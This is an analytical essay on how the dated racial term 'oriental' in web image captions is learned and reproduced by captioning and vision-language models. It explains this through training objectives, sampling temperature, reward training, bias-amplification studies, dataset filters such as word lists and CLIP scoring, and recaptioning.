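Published counts of captions that use "oriental" for a person are hard to find for any large image-text corpus. Girrbach and colleagues came close when they searched LAION-400M for pictures of East Asian people using a list of keywords that included "Oriental". They also used "Negro" and "Colored" to look for pictures of Black people. But they were collecting pictures to train a classifier, and their table of keywords does not show how many captions each one matched.

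The first number would not be difficult to get. Elazar and colleagues built tools that cover LAION-2B-en and can find and count every text containing a given word. They have released the code. A researcher could also search the captions without downloading any pictures, as the 2021 audit did for "Latina". The caption files, including web addresses and other details, take up 54 gigabytes for LAION-400M and 321 for LAION-2B-en, so either would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

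Sorting the matches is harder, because the raw total would include captions about rugs, lilies, cats, hotels and parts of the Spanish coast. A researcher could remove exact duplicates, draw 1,000 of the remaining captions at random and have two people read each one alongside its picture. If 100 of the 1,000 used the word for a person, the share among all the distinct matches would be about 10%, give or take 2 percentage points. Multiplying that share by the number of distinct matches would estimate how many describe people this way. A second estimate that counted the duplicates would be closer to what a model is trained on, unless its developers removed them first.

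Repeating the same steps for "Asian" would show how often writers chose one word over the other. Sorting both sets of captions by website would show whether most uses of "oriental" for people come from shops, archives, pornography or somewhere else.

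## How does a word in the training captions become a word in a description?

During training, software repeatedly adjusts a captioning model so that the captions in its training data become more probable. If some of those captions call people "oriental", the adjustments raise the probability of that word for similar pictures. How far they raise it depends mostly on how often annotators chose the word over the alternatives. Whether the word appears in a description also depends on how the software picks words.

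### The training objective

Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022), in *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual objective, known as cross-entropy loss. With v for the picture and t₁ to tₙ for the words of one human caption, the loss is

L = −[log p(t₁ | v) + log p(t₂ | t₁, v) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)]

Honda and colleagues divide this sum by the number of words, which doesn't affect the argument here. Training adjusts the model's settings to make the total loss over all captions as small as possible. A word to which the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss. With natural logarithms, a word with a probability of 0.02 adds 3.9, and one with 0.001 adds 6.9.

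Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 captions of very similar pictures read "A young ___ woman selling oranges". The missing word is "Asian" in 90 of them, "Chinese" in 8 and "oriental" in 2. The loss from that one position is

−(90 log p_A + 8 log p_C + 2 log p_O)

The three probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so raising one means lowering another. Moving a tiny amount δ from "Asian" to "oriental" adds 90δ/p_A to the loss and removes 2δ/p_O. At the minimum these two amounts must be equal, and the same is true for every other pair. The only probabilities that satisfy this are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the proportions in which the annotators used the words.

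At those values the loss is 37.5. Lowering the probability of "oriental" to 0.001 and raising that of "Asian" by the difference increases the loss to 41.6. Raising "oriental" to 0.10 and lowering "Asian" to match increases it to 42.7. The loss is calculated the same way for dated words as for any others, so a model that never used "oriental" would score worse than one that used it as often as the annotators did.

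Real models match such proportions only roughly. A model uses the same settings for every picture in the corpus, so captions of quite different scenes also affect the result. Some developers, including Honda and colleagues, exclude words that occur fewer than five times in the training captions.

### From probabilities to captions

A model that has learned 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 can still produce very different captions. Developers often adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, T, before the software picks a word at random:

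p_T(w) = p(w)^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p(u)^(1/T) over all words u)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the words that were already likely. At 0.5, for example, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| How the software picks | "Asian" | "Chinese" | "oriental" | "oriental" per million captions |
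|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 99.17% | 0.78% | 0.05% | about 490 |
| Temperature 0.75 | 95.6% | 3.8% | 0.6% | about 6,000 |
| Temperature 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 20,000 |

These figures count only captions that mention the woman's ancestry. If the model mentions it in one caption out of ten, the figures in the last column fall to a tenth of their value. Howard and colleagues, who found "oriental" on the word lists of five models, sampled at a temperature of 0.75. A developer who ran the same models at a lower temperature would probably have seen the word less often, even though the models had learned the same things.

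If 60 of 100 captions for women in silk robes used "oriental", software that always picks the most likely word would write it for every such picture. The word's share of the captions for a particular kind of picture can therefore matter more than its total across all the training captions.

### The missing "Japanese"

Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence on rare words from the captioning model AoANet.

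| Word | Times in the training captions | Times in AoANet's captions |
|---|---|---|
| "Japanese" | 69 | 0 |
| "Uncooked" | 88 | 2 |
| "Soaked" | 61 | 6 |

Their conclusion that rarity alone doesn't explain the missing racial descriptors is based on these counts, which include only two comparison words. If AoANet had used "Japanese" at the same rate as "uncooked", relative to how often each word appears in the training captions, the expected count would be about 1.6, and a count of zero would happen by chance about one time in five. At the rate for "soaked", the expected count would be 6.8, and zero would be very unlikely.

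The worked example suggests an explanation in which the model treats racial words like any others. "Soaked" may well be the most likely adjective for a dog that has just come out of a lake. "Japanese" competes with "Asian" and, more importantly, with no racial word at all, since COCO's workers seldom mentioned race. A word can therefore occur 69 times in training without ever being the most likely choice for a picture. A researcher could check this explanation by looking up the probability that AoANet gives "Japanese" for pictures whose human captions include it.

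A second stage of training may also have contributed. *Attention on Attention for Image Captioning* (2019), which introduced AoANet, describes training the model first on cross-entropy and then on CIDEr-D, a score for how closely a caption resembles the human captions of the same picture. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) had used this kind of reward training for FC and Att2in, two other models that Zhao and colleagues tested. In this method, the model writes one caption by random sampling and another by always choosing the most likely word. Training then makes the sampled caption more probable if it scores higher than the other caption and less probable if it scores lower.

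Honda and colleagues showed that this procedure lowers the probability of rare words, because the model seldom samples them and so they are seldom rewarded. They counted how many different words, from a vocabulary of about 9,500, three models used to caption a set of COCO pictures.

| Model | Cross-entropy only | With reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Att2in | 689 | 445 |
| UpDown | 878 | 577 |
| Transformer | 935 | 753 |

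After reward training, the Transformer model wrote the same caption for four different pictures. Honda and colleagues treat the small vocabulary of reward-trained models as a defect, and they largely fixed it by briefly retraining the last layer on human captions. One version of this retraining raised Att2in's vocabulary from 445 words to 1,197, and the captions became more specific. They didn't look at offensive language, but a method that restores "docked" and "tied" by favoring rare words in human captions could also restore "oriental" if those captions contain it.

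Reward training doesn't by itself explain why "soaked" survived in AoANet's captions and "Japanese" did not, because the two words were about equally rare.

### How many examples does a model need?

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" and "abbey", occurred in five image-text corpora, then tested 10 versions of CLIP and 24 image generators on those concepts. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the count, so going from 100 examples to 1,000 helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The pattern held when they removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test material.

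Udandarao and colleagues measured how well 34 models recognize or draw things. None of those models writes captions, so the study doesn't show that a captioning model would fail to learn a word as rare as "oriental". "Oriental" and "Asian" don't name visually different things. A model can learn what East Asian people tend to look like from captions that say "Asian", and it then needs only enough examples of "oriental" to learn that some writers use it instead. Those examples can come from plain text.

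*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) studies how many training pictures an image generator needs before it can recognizably imitate something, such as Van Gogh's style or a celebrity's face. The paper describes training many generators on different numbers of pictures as far too expensive, so it compares concepts that appear different numbers of times in an existing generator's training data. The same shortcut would be risky for racial terms, because "oriental" and "Asian" differ in much more than frequency. They appear on different websites, in texts of different ages and beside different objects.

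### Do captioning models strengthen the biases in their data?

Bias amplification occurs when a model's output contains a stronger association than its training data did. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) tested nine captioning models for it in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*. They trained classifiers to guess from a caption whether the person in the picture had lighter or darker skin, and scored the guesses so that an unbiased set of captions would get 25. Human captions scored between 26.0 and 27.6, and every model's captions scored higher, between 31.3 and 35.2.

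This result provides little evidence about "oriental", partly because of how Hirota and colleagues made the comparison fair. People use a wider range of words than models do, so before scoring the human captions, the researchers blanked out every word that the model never used. If a worker wrote "oriental" but the model never did, the word was excluded from the comparison.

The score is also rather unstable. When Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) recalculated it in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* with a different treatment of the missing words, the figure for the FC model went from 7.6 points of amplification to about −4. They propose a replacement that measures two directions of bias separately, for example whether a model mentions a knife too readily when it detects a woman, or a woman too readily when it detects a knife.

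For race, Nair and colleagues report the second direction, the influence of objects on what a caption conveys about skin color. Nine of the ten models trained on COCO showed amplification with all ten text encoders the researchers tried. Three other models, including LLaVA, were trained on different data, so their scores can't show amplification of COCO's biases. LLaVA's race scores are also identical to its gender scores on six of the encoders, which looks like a copying error.

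In their masking test, covering the people in the pictures with boxes raised the score for a model called BLIP from 0.16 to 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1. With the person hidden, the model relied more on the surroundings. Relying on surroundings might also make "oriental" more likely when a picture contains a silk robe or a paper lantern, but none of these studies tested that.

A preference for likely words can lead a system to amplify differences between groups and also to write fewer demeaning words than people do, as Wang and colleagues found with VinVL. If 60% of captions for one group mention a street and 40% of those for another do, a system that always picks the likelier option will mention it for every picture of the first group and none of the second. It will also never write a word that people choose only 2% of the time.

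### Which part of the system supplies the word?

An early captioning model could learn words only from captions. Zhao and colleagues' Transformer model produced "a group of indians" for a picture whose human-written captions contained no such word, so it must have learned the word from captions of other pictures. A vision-language model may also have learned such a word from plain text.

Howard and colleagues compared their five vision-language models with the text-only language models they were built on. Instead of a picture, they gave each language model a sentence saying that it was looking at a picture of, for example, an Asian accountant, followed by the usual request for five keywords. For each matched set, they used an automatic scorer to measure the gap in toxicity between the most and least toxic responses. The gaps for each vision-language model correlated with those for its language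 model, with r ranging from 0.50 for LLaVA-Gemma to 0.77 for the smaller LLaVA-1.5. Three of the five had larger average gaps than their language models for all types of matched set, but InstructBLIP and LLaVA-Gemma mostly did not.

The correlations suggest that much of the bias existed before the system could process pictures, but they concern toxicity, not dated words. The test sentence also contained the word "Asian", which could have steered the language model away from "oriental". A better prompt for testing dated words would describe the person without a racial word, perhaps as a woman who grew up in Osaka.

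InstructBLIP and the smaller LLaVA-1.5 are built on the same language model, Vicuna-7b-v1.5, yet "oriental" appears on four of LLaVA's seven published lists for Asian people and on only one of InstructBLIP's. If the language model alone determined word choice, the lists should be more alike. They are a crude measure, but the difference suggests that training with pictures also affects the choice of word.

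Wang and colleagues propose a more systematic way to narrow down the source of a problem. Their method compares the system's caption with three earlier stages: labels that people give the picture, labels from the system's vision model, and captions that people write.

| The problem is in the system's caption but not in | Possible sources, according to Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| People's labels | The human captions or the system as a whole |
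| The vision model's labels | The human captions or the language model |
| People's captions | The system as a whole |

If the vision model labels the market photograph "woman, orange, stall" and the caption says "an oriental woman", the word "oriental" didn't come from the vision model. Even if the human captions of that picture don't contain the word, the system may have learned it from captions of other pictures, as with "indians". Wang and colleagues write that a problem absent from the human captions can't have come from them, but this holds only for the captions of the picture in question.

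The method is also hard to apply to newer systems. VinVL's vision model produces labels in words, whereas most vision-language models pass on lists of numbers. Wang and colleagues suggest using labels from the vision model's earlier training instead, but this works only if that training involved labels. Their software also replaces each word with its WordNet entry, which may blur the difference between near-synonyms. Researchers tracing "oriental" would therefore have to keep the exact words.

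### Instruction and preference training

Developers usually train a vision-language model further before they release it. In instruction training, they show it requests paired with good answers and use the same cross-entropy loss as before. If those answers use "Asian" a thousand times and never use "oriental", the probability of "oriental" falls, but it may hardly change if the answers rarely describe Asian people.

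Preference training starts from judgments about which of two answers is better. The software then makes answers of the preferred kind more probable while keeping the model close to what it was. In the standard formulation, the ideal result for an answer y is

p_new(y) = p_old(y) × exp(r(y) / β) ÷ Z

Here r(y) is the reward, β sets how closely the model keeps to its old behavior, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reward makes the factor for "oriental" a hundredth of the factor for the other two words. Its probability in the worked example then falls from 2% to about 0.02%, or 200 per million at a temperature of 1. If the people who compare answers never come across the word, or don't mind it, the reward may not lower its probability at all.

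The five open models that Howard and colleagues tested all wrote "oriental", even though they were built from language models that had already been trained to follow instructions. Such training therefore doesn't reliably remove the word.

GPT-4o's lists don't include the word, but refusals may explain part of its cleaner record. The model declined to give keywords for 4% to 6% of the pictures of obese people, about five times as often as for the other groups in that test. Howard and colleagues suggest that a separate safeguard may have blocked offensive answers after the model wrote them, which would have kept those answers out of the word lists.

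### A retraining experiment

The link between the objective and the annotators' proportions is mathematical, and Honda and colleagues showed by experiment that reward training narrows a model's vocabulary. That "oriental" in the training captions leads to "oriental" in a description is still an inference, because none of these studies changed how often the word occurs in training and then counted how often it appeared in the output.

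Such an experiment is feasible. Retraining a large image generator many times may be too expensive, but Hirota and colleagues retrained their captioning models on COCO for a single paper. COCO probably has too few captions that mention Asian people, so a larger collection such as Conceptual Captions would be better. Researchers could find the captions that call a person "Asian" or "oriental" and make four versions of the collection, identical except that "oriental" accounts for 0%, 2%, 10% or 60% of those uses. They would train several models on each version from different random starting points, have them caption the same new pictures, and count how often each model uses the two words.

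If the models reproduce the proportions in the training captions, "oriental" should appear in about 200 of every 10,000 sampled captions that use either word in the 2% version, give or take about 27. A much lower count would mean that models lose rare racial terms even without reward training. When the software always picks the most likely word, "oriental" should be almost absent from the first three versions and dominant in the fourth.

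The 0% version would also help show where the word comes from. A model that learned English only from those captions could not write "oriental" about a person unless it had picked up the word from captions of rugs or hotels. If a model built on a pretrained language model used the word far more often, the extra uses would come from the text that language model was trained on, and cleaning the captions would not remove them.

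## Can filtering remove these words from training data?

Filtering could remove most captions that call a person "oriental", but developers built the filters in common use to catch pornography, hostility, clumsy text, or text that doesn't match its picture. The table shows what each method would do to an invented alt text, "young oriental woman with fan, stock photo". Three of the methods belong to particular collections: Google's Conceptual Captions; RedCaps, which has captioned pictures from the discussion site Reddit; and ImageNet, which sorts pictures into named categories.

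| Method | What it removes | Result for the alt text |
|---|---|---|
| Common word list | Texts with sexual words, swear words or slurs | Probably stays |
| Hate classifier | Hostile texts | Probably stays |
| CLIP filter | Texts that don't match the picture | Probably stays |
| Conceptual Captions rules | Texts that don't read like sentences, among others | Goes |
| RedCaps filters | Texts with listed words, and many pictures of people | Probably goes |
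| ImageNet category review | Unsuitable category names | Not affected |
| Recaptioning from the picture alone | Every original text | Goes, but the new caption may contain "oriental" |

Where the alt text goes, the word "oriental" isn't the reason.

### Word lists

A word-list filter deletes any text that contains a word on a fixed list. The best-known list comes from the stock-photo company Shutterstock, which wanted to keep certain words out of search suggestions. According to npm's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, its test for a word was "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The company admits that the answer varies between cultures and that it makes a best guess.

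Google researchers later used the list to clean C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), a huge collection of web pages for training language models. C4 also affects image generators. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* explains that Google trained the language model T5 on C4 and built T5 into its image generator Imagen.

"Oriental" is probably not on the C4 list, since it is absent from *swearWords.json*, a file on GitHub that looks like an older copy of that list. Most of the file's roughly 340 terms are sexual. It also includes several racial slurs and "negro", but not "Asiatic", "colored" or "Eskimo". A filter using this file would keep the invented alt text, though it would delete "sexy oriental woman" because of "sexy". Because of "negro", it would also delete any page that reproduces Martin Luther King Jr.'s "I Have a Dream" speech and, on Spanish captions, *vestido negro* ("black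 dress").

Zhao and colleagues searched COCO's captions with a different list, *profane-words*. Its compiler merged several existing lists and removed some acceptable words, but warns that others may remain and admits not knowing what at least half of the words mean. The documentation doesn't mention outdated racial terms, and Zhao and colleagues don't report which words they matched, so it's unclear from their count whether any COCO caption contains "oriental".

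WordNet, the database of word senses, is more useful because it labels the word as offensive. Its noun entry, which wordnet.dk's *oriental person* reproduces, includes the warning that "the term is regarded as offensive by Asians", although the same definition uses the phrase "an Oriental race". A developer could search WordNet's definitions for similar warnings and list the words they apply to. But this warning is attached to the noun, while the alt text uses the adjective, and a filter that ignored the difference would also delete captions about oriental rugs.

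Shutterstock's list is no longer maintained. Its successor, Hugging Face's *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, combines lists from around the web and has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages. A longer list is more likely to include "oriental", but also words that almost nobody minds. V2's compilers suggest using matches as one of several signs of a text's quality, which is safer than deleting every match.

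### What C4's list deleted

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version that went through every cleaning step except the word list. The list removed about 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion), presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

The team sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Of the identity terms the team checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be deleted along with the documents containing them.

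The deletions also fell very unevenly across varieties of English.

| Variety of English | Share of documents deleted |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The model that assigned these labels was trained on tweets, and its creators originally meant the "other" category to capture English associated with Asian Americans. Web pages differ from tweets, so the model may have labeled some pages as African American English because they contained slang or swearing. That would exaggerate the gap, though it would have to happen very often to explain the difference between 42% and 6.2%. After filtering, only 0.07% of C4's documents were labeled African American English.

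Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web data at all. The losses would probably be smaller for captions, because a seven-word alt text is far less likely to contain a listed word than a page of about 1,400 tokens, the average length of the deleted pages. The filter would still make the same kind of error, however, because it would match words regardless of how the writer used them.

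The list also missed some of what it was supposed to catch. According to Knowing Machines, the Washington Post found more than 72,000 instances of "swastika" in C4, although the word is on the list. Different versions of the list or a fault in the matching could explain this.

### Precision and recall

Suppose a developer adds "oriental" to a word list. In an invented sample of 1,000 captions that contain the word, 300 describe people. The other 700 describe rugs, lilies, cats and perhaps the odd "oriental ruby", a gem sense that the American Heritage Dictionary includes. Two measures show how well a filter does:

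precision = unwanted captions deleted ÷ all captions deleted

recall = unwanted captions deleted ÷ all unwanted captions

Deleting all 1,000 captions removes every unwanted one, but most of the deletions are mistakes. A narrower rule deletes a caption only if a noun for a person, such as "woman" or "boy", appears near "oriental".

| Rule | Captions about people deleted | Other captions deleted | Precision | Recall |
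|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every caption with "oriental" | 300 | 700 | 30% | 100% |
| Delete only if a person noun is nearby | 240 | 20 | 92% | 80% |

The 20 mistakes might include "woman sitting on an oriental rug". The 60 captions that the rule misses might include "oriental beauty with fan" and "two Orientals at a tea house", which have no separate noun for a person. Software that analyzes grammar could avoid some of these errors by checking whether "oriental" modifies "woman" or "rug", but short alt texts often have very little grammar to analyze.

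The missed captions still affect a model. Suppose another 29,700 captions in the corpus call a person "Asian". Before filtering, "oriental" accounts for 1% of the captions that use either word, and after the careful rule it accounts for about 0.2%. If a model matched those proportions and sampled at a temperature of 1, filtering would reduce its uses of "oriental" from 10,000 per million such captions to about 2,000. That is a large improvement, but a popular system would still produce the word regularly.

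A developer might reasonably prefer the crude rule of removing every caption that contains "oriental", since losing some rug captions matters little in a corpus of billions. But the model would then be trained on very few examples of "oriental rug", a standard trade name. The rule would do more damage to Spanish and Portuguese captions, where the word usually just means "eastern", unless software identified the language first.

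Software could replace the word instead of deleting the caption. If it changed "oriental" to "Asian" wherever the careful rule found a match, the corpus would keep all 240 pictures of people, and the 20 mistakes would become phrases like "an Asian rug", which do little harm. But replacement can also introduce errors about people. In a caption for Rembrandt's *Man in Oriental Costume*, "Asian" would suggest to many American readers that the man is Chinese or Japanese.

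Precision is easier to check than recall because it only requires reading a sample of the deleted captions, while recall also requires reading captions that the filter kept. In the example, the careful rule keeps 740 captions with "oriental", and 60 of them describe people, so a sample of 200 would include only about 16 that describe people.

### Hate classifiers and quality filters

The invented alt text contains nothing hostile, so it would probably pass a hate classifier at any ordinary threshold. A developer could lower the threshold enough to remove it, but that would also remove a lot of unrelated text.

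*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) tested seven filters on web text that mentioned well-known people. Three were classifiers that developers had already used on training data. All three removed less than 1% of the mentions, and they often flagged different sentences as harmful. One classifier, profanity-check, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another, a FastText model, flagged. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's statement that a corpus has passed a hate classifier unless the developer names the classifier and the threshold.

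Precision can also make such a classifier look better than it is. Suppose it flags 6 of the 300 captions that call people "oriental" and 2 of the other 700. Its precision is 75%, so anyone who reviewed only the deletions would be fairly satisfied, but its recall is 2%.

The test also compared the effects on different groups. "Postcolonial" here covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans.

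| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Wikipedia-based quality filter | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

Each figure is the share of a group's mentions that the filter removed. The Shutterstock list removed the largest share for women, partly because it targets pornography. Among Western women, pornographic actors lost the most mentions. The Hatebase list concentrates on racism and misogyny, so it seems more relevant to outdated racial terms, but its five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white". Few readers would want to delete every sentence with either phrase.

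Quality filters, which keep text that resembles a trusted source, proved a poor substitute for hate classifiers. The filter that used pages popular on Reddit as its trusted source kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the lists or classifiers had flagged, so the share of flagged sentences in the remaining text rose by about a quarter. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the quality of a text is not a reliable guide to its safety.

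### The CLIP filter

CLIP converts a picture into one list of numbers and a text into another. The filter then calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction. If a is the picture's list and b the text's, the score is

s = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for how large the numbers in each list are. During training, OpenAI's software raised this score for pictures paired with their own texts and lowered it for mismatched pairs.

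If the invented alt text scored 0.29, it would pass the threshold for LAION-2B-en but fail the stricter one for LAION-400M. Whether "oriental" is offensive would not affect either result. The word may even raise the score if CLIP has learned that web pages use it for East Asian people, because it would then match the picture.

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined the filter on 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool, the raw collection behind DataComp, a benchmark for methods of choosing training data. The filter kept the 30% of pairs with the highest scores, but it kept 48% of pairs with English text and 61% of those whose text included "woman" or "women". Pairs from stock-photo sites also passed at much higher rates than average. The invented alt text has all of these features, so it has a good chance of passing.

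Texts that mentioned Asian people passed filtering more often if they also mentioned women than if they mentioned men. Hong and colleagues suggest this is connected to the sexualized image of Asian women in American culture. They didn't search for "oriental", but their code is public, so someone else could add the term.

The filter tended to remove material about groups that were already scarce in the data. Texts with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" passed less often than texts with other identity terms. Amazon's face-analysis software found 42.1% more pictures of a lone man than of a lone woman before filtering, and 63.9% more afterward. Hong and colleagues also grouped the faces by race, using CLIP's representation of them. The Asian group had the lowest pass rate, below the White, Latino and Black groups.

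Language may explain why the filter favors texts about Asian women but disfavors pictures of Asian people. OpenAI trained CLIP on English, and many pictures of Asian people come from pages in other languages, whose texts CLIP matches poorly. English made up about 36% of the texts before filtering, and its pass rate implies that it made up roughly 57% afterward. If this explanation is right, an English-speaking seller's caption "oriental woman" is more likely to reach the training data than a Korean caption written by the woman's own family. Said's complaint that outsiders do most of the describing would then apply to the filter as well as to the web.

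Hong and colleagues caution that different pass rates don't prove that CLIP penalizes a group as such, because some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt text. Whatever the cause, the developer ends up with the same corpus.

### Stricter collections

Under the rules that Google published for Conceptual Captions in 2018, software trims stock phrases such as "stock photo", then discards any caption that lacks a noun, a preposition or a determiner (a word such as "a" or "the"). It would discard "Young oriental woman with fan", which has no determiner, but "A young oriental woman with a fan" would pass this test. The software also discards text that it rates as profane or pornographic, but this caption is neither.

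The next step replaces names with general terms, but it would leave "oriental" unchanged because the word is an ordinary adjective. Software that can turn a film star's name into "actor" could also turn "oriental woman" into "woman". Google later relaxed many of its rules to build a larger collection, CC12M, so captions could get into it more easily.

*RedCaps* (2021) describes a collection built to have few people in it. Its creators chose Reddit forums about animals, objects, scenery and activities, avoided forums for sexual material, and dropped captions that contained any of 400 listed words. If someone had posted the fan picture on Reddit with the invented alt text as its title, the word filter might well have kept it, but the choice of forums would probably have excluded it. Choosing forums this way avoids most descriptions of people, whether offensive or not, so a captioning model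 trained only on RedCaps would learn little about describing a woman at a market. The creators warn against using the collection for predictions about people and say that some harmful language may remain.

Unlike the other collections, ImageNet labels its images with category names from WordNet rather than captions. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) reviews its 2,832 categories of people and concludes that at most 158 should remain, which would remove at least 94% of them. The review considered whether each category was safe and how easily a picture could show it. "Scuba diver" passed on both counts.

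"Oriental person" would be a poor category on both counts, since WordNet labels the term offensive and a photograph can't establish ancestry. But removing a category doesn't change any alt text. The method also requires people to judge each item, which is practical for 2,832 names but impossible for 5.85 billion captions. A developer could apply it to only the most common racial descriptors in a corpus, of which there may be only a few hundred, and then write a rule for each.

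### Is deletion worth it?

The case for filtering is that captioning models roughly reproduce the proportions in their training captions, so fewer captions with "oriental" should lead to fewer descriptions with it. Girrbach and colleagues found a similar link for gender. Using a straight-line fit, they predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion from how often men and women appeared with particular descriptions in LAION-400M. This is a correlation, and it concerns gender, but it suggests that changes in the data carry over to the models.

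Zhao and colleagues recommend removing human captions that contain slurs or other offensive ideas. They also suggest that dataset creators could tell annotators not to include racial descriptors. That instruction would take almost no effort and wouldn't remove anyone's picture from the dataset, but it can't change existing alt text.

Filtering can make a group less visible in the data, which is the main worry of Dodge and colleagues. The worry applies here because deleting a caption that calls someone "oriental" also removes the picture of that person. In the worked example, the careful rule would remove 240 of 30,000 pictures, or 0.8%. That is much less than the 42% of African American English documents that C4's list removed, and replacing the word instead of deleting the caption would lose no pictures. So the evidence against broad lists is not good evidence against a narrow rule about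 one word.

A harder objection to answer is that vision-language models also learn from plain text, which cleaning the captions doesn't change. A developer could filter that text as well, but the word belongs in old books, and deleting them would sacrifice a lot for better captions.

Too much filtering could also leave a model unable to recognize offensive language. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues, which found that removing toxic text from training data made language models worse at detecting toxicity. A model that only writes captions can do without this skill, but one that also answers questions needs it, for example when a user asks why an old museum label sounds rude.

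Developers seem to have lost interest in this kind of filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found a shift toward correcting models after pretraining. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and several other systems mention no filter for harmful text. Meta's Llama 3 team detected toxic text but kept it, and used the detection results at a later stage. The newest systems in the survey date from 2024, and a company may filter without saying so, but companies now publish little about filtering that outsiders can check.

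### Recaptioning

Recaptioning keeps the pictures and replaces all the texts. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes it as standard for training image generators. The researchers released new captions for about 490 million pictures, all written by one vision-language model, Qwen3.5-35B. In the paper's formal description, that model works from the picture and a set of instructions, without the original text, so the invented alt text would disappear completely, along with "stock photo". The Qwen team's own method for web pictures also gave the captioning model the old text, so its wording could carry over into the new captions.

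Recaptioning can make "oriental" more or less frequent, depending on the captioning model and how often the original alt text used the word. For three of the older models that Howard and colleagues tested, the minimum rate for young Asians was about 0.08%. If 1% of the alt texts for such pictures used the word, recaptioning at that rate would cut its frequency to about a twelfth. If only 0.04% did, it would double the frequency. Nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth without counting the word in the alt text.

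Recaptioning also replaces the wording of millions of writers with that of one model, whose favored phrases can spread throughout a collection. Oh and colleagues measured how many captions in several existing collections open with a formula such as "The image shows". In PixelProse, a recaptioned version of CC12M, all of them do, and in another collection, PD12M, 99.98% do. At most 2.3% of their own captions, which imitate the way users write requests to image generators, open this way. If a captioning model has even a slight tendency to write "oriental", the word can appear in captions for pictures whose original alt text never mentioned race.

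Longer captions add to the risk because they have more room for a guess about ancestry. Oh and colleagues report that their new captions average between 164 and 189 words. But a long caption doesn't need a racial descriptor. Girrbach and colleagues, who asked for plain and objective language, print a machine caption of a woman that mentions her long, straight black hair, dark blazer and neutral expression, but not her race.

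Oh and colleagues write that "every recaptioning policy injects bias", but their audit doesn't count racial terms. It measures length, similarity to users' requests, the number of specific claims, repetition, and whether the picture supports the claims. For the last measure, a claim that a woman is "oriental" would fall under attributes, and two other vision-language models would judge it against the picture. If they treated the word as a synonym for "Asian", they would probably mark the claim as supported, and the caption would gain a point for accuracy.

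CC12M is well suited to separating the effect of recaptioning from that of the model. Oh and colleagues compare their captions with three earlier sets for the same pictures, each made by a different method. Researchers could count how often "oriental" describes a person in each set and compare the counts with the original alt text. If the word became rarer in all four sets, recaptioning in general would be part of the reason, but if it became rarer in some and more common in others, the choice of captioning model would matter more.

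A developer who recaptions images can use software to find new captions that contain "oriental" and have the model rewrite them, with an instruction not to use the word for people. Low precision matters much less here, because a false alarm about a rug only means generating one more caption, and no picture is lost. The developer can therefore use the crude rule, which has a recall of 100%, and check only the rewritten captions for any that still use "oriental" for people.

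## What should a description say instead?

A system that no longer writes "oriental" needs another way to describe the woman at the market. It has four main choices, shown here. The name in the last caption is invented.

| Choice | Caption |
|---|---|
| Leave race out | "A woman selling oranges" |
| Describe visible features | "A light-skinned woman with straight black hair selling oranges" |
| Use a current group name | "An Asian woman selling oranges" |
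| Repeat what she or a reliable source says | "Linh Tran, a Vietnamese American farmer, selling oranges" |

### Leaving race out

A caption that doesn't mention race can't get it wrong. Leaving race out for everyone also avoids the habit of COCO's workers, who mentioned race far more often for Black people than for white people.

*It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 25 screen-reader users, all of them people of color, non-binary or transgender. Several worried that always mentioning race in a description would draw attention to race when a sighted person might notice something else first. Of the 22 who posted photos at least once a month, only three regularly mentioned their own race, gender and disabilities in their captions. The main reason was that the others assumed their friends already knew what they looked like.

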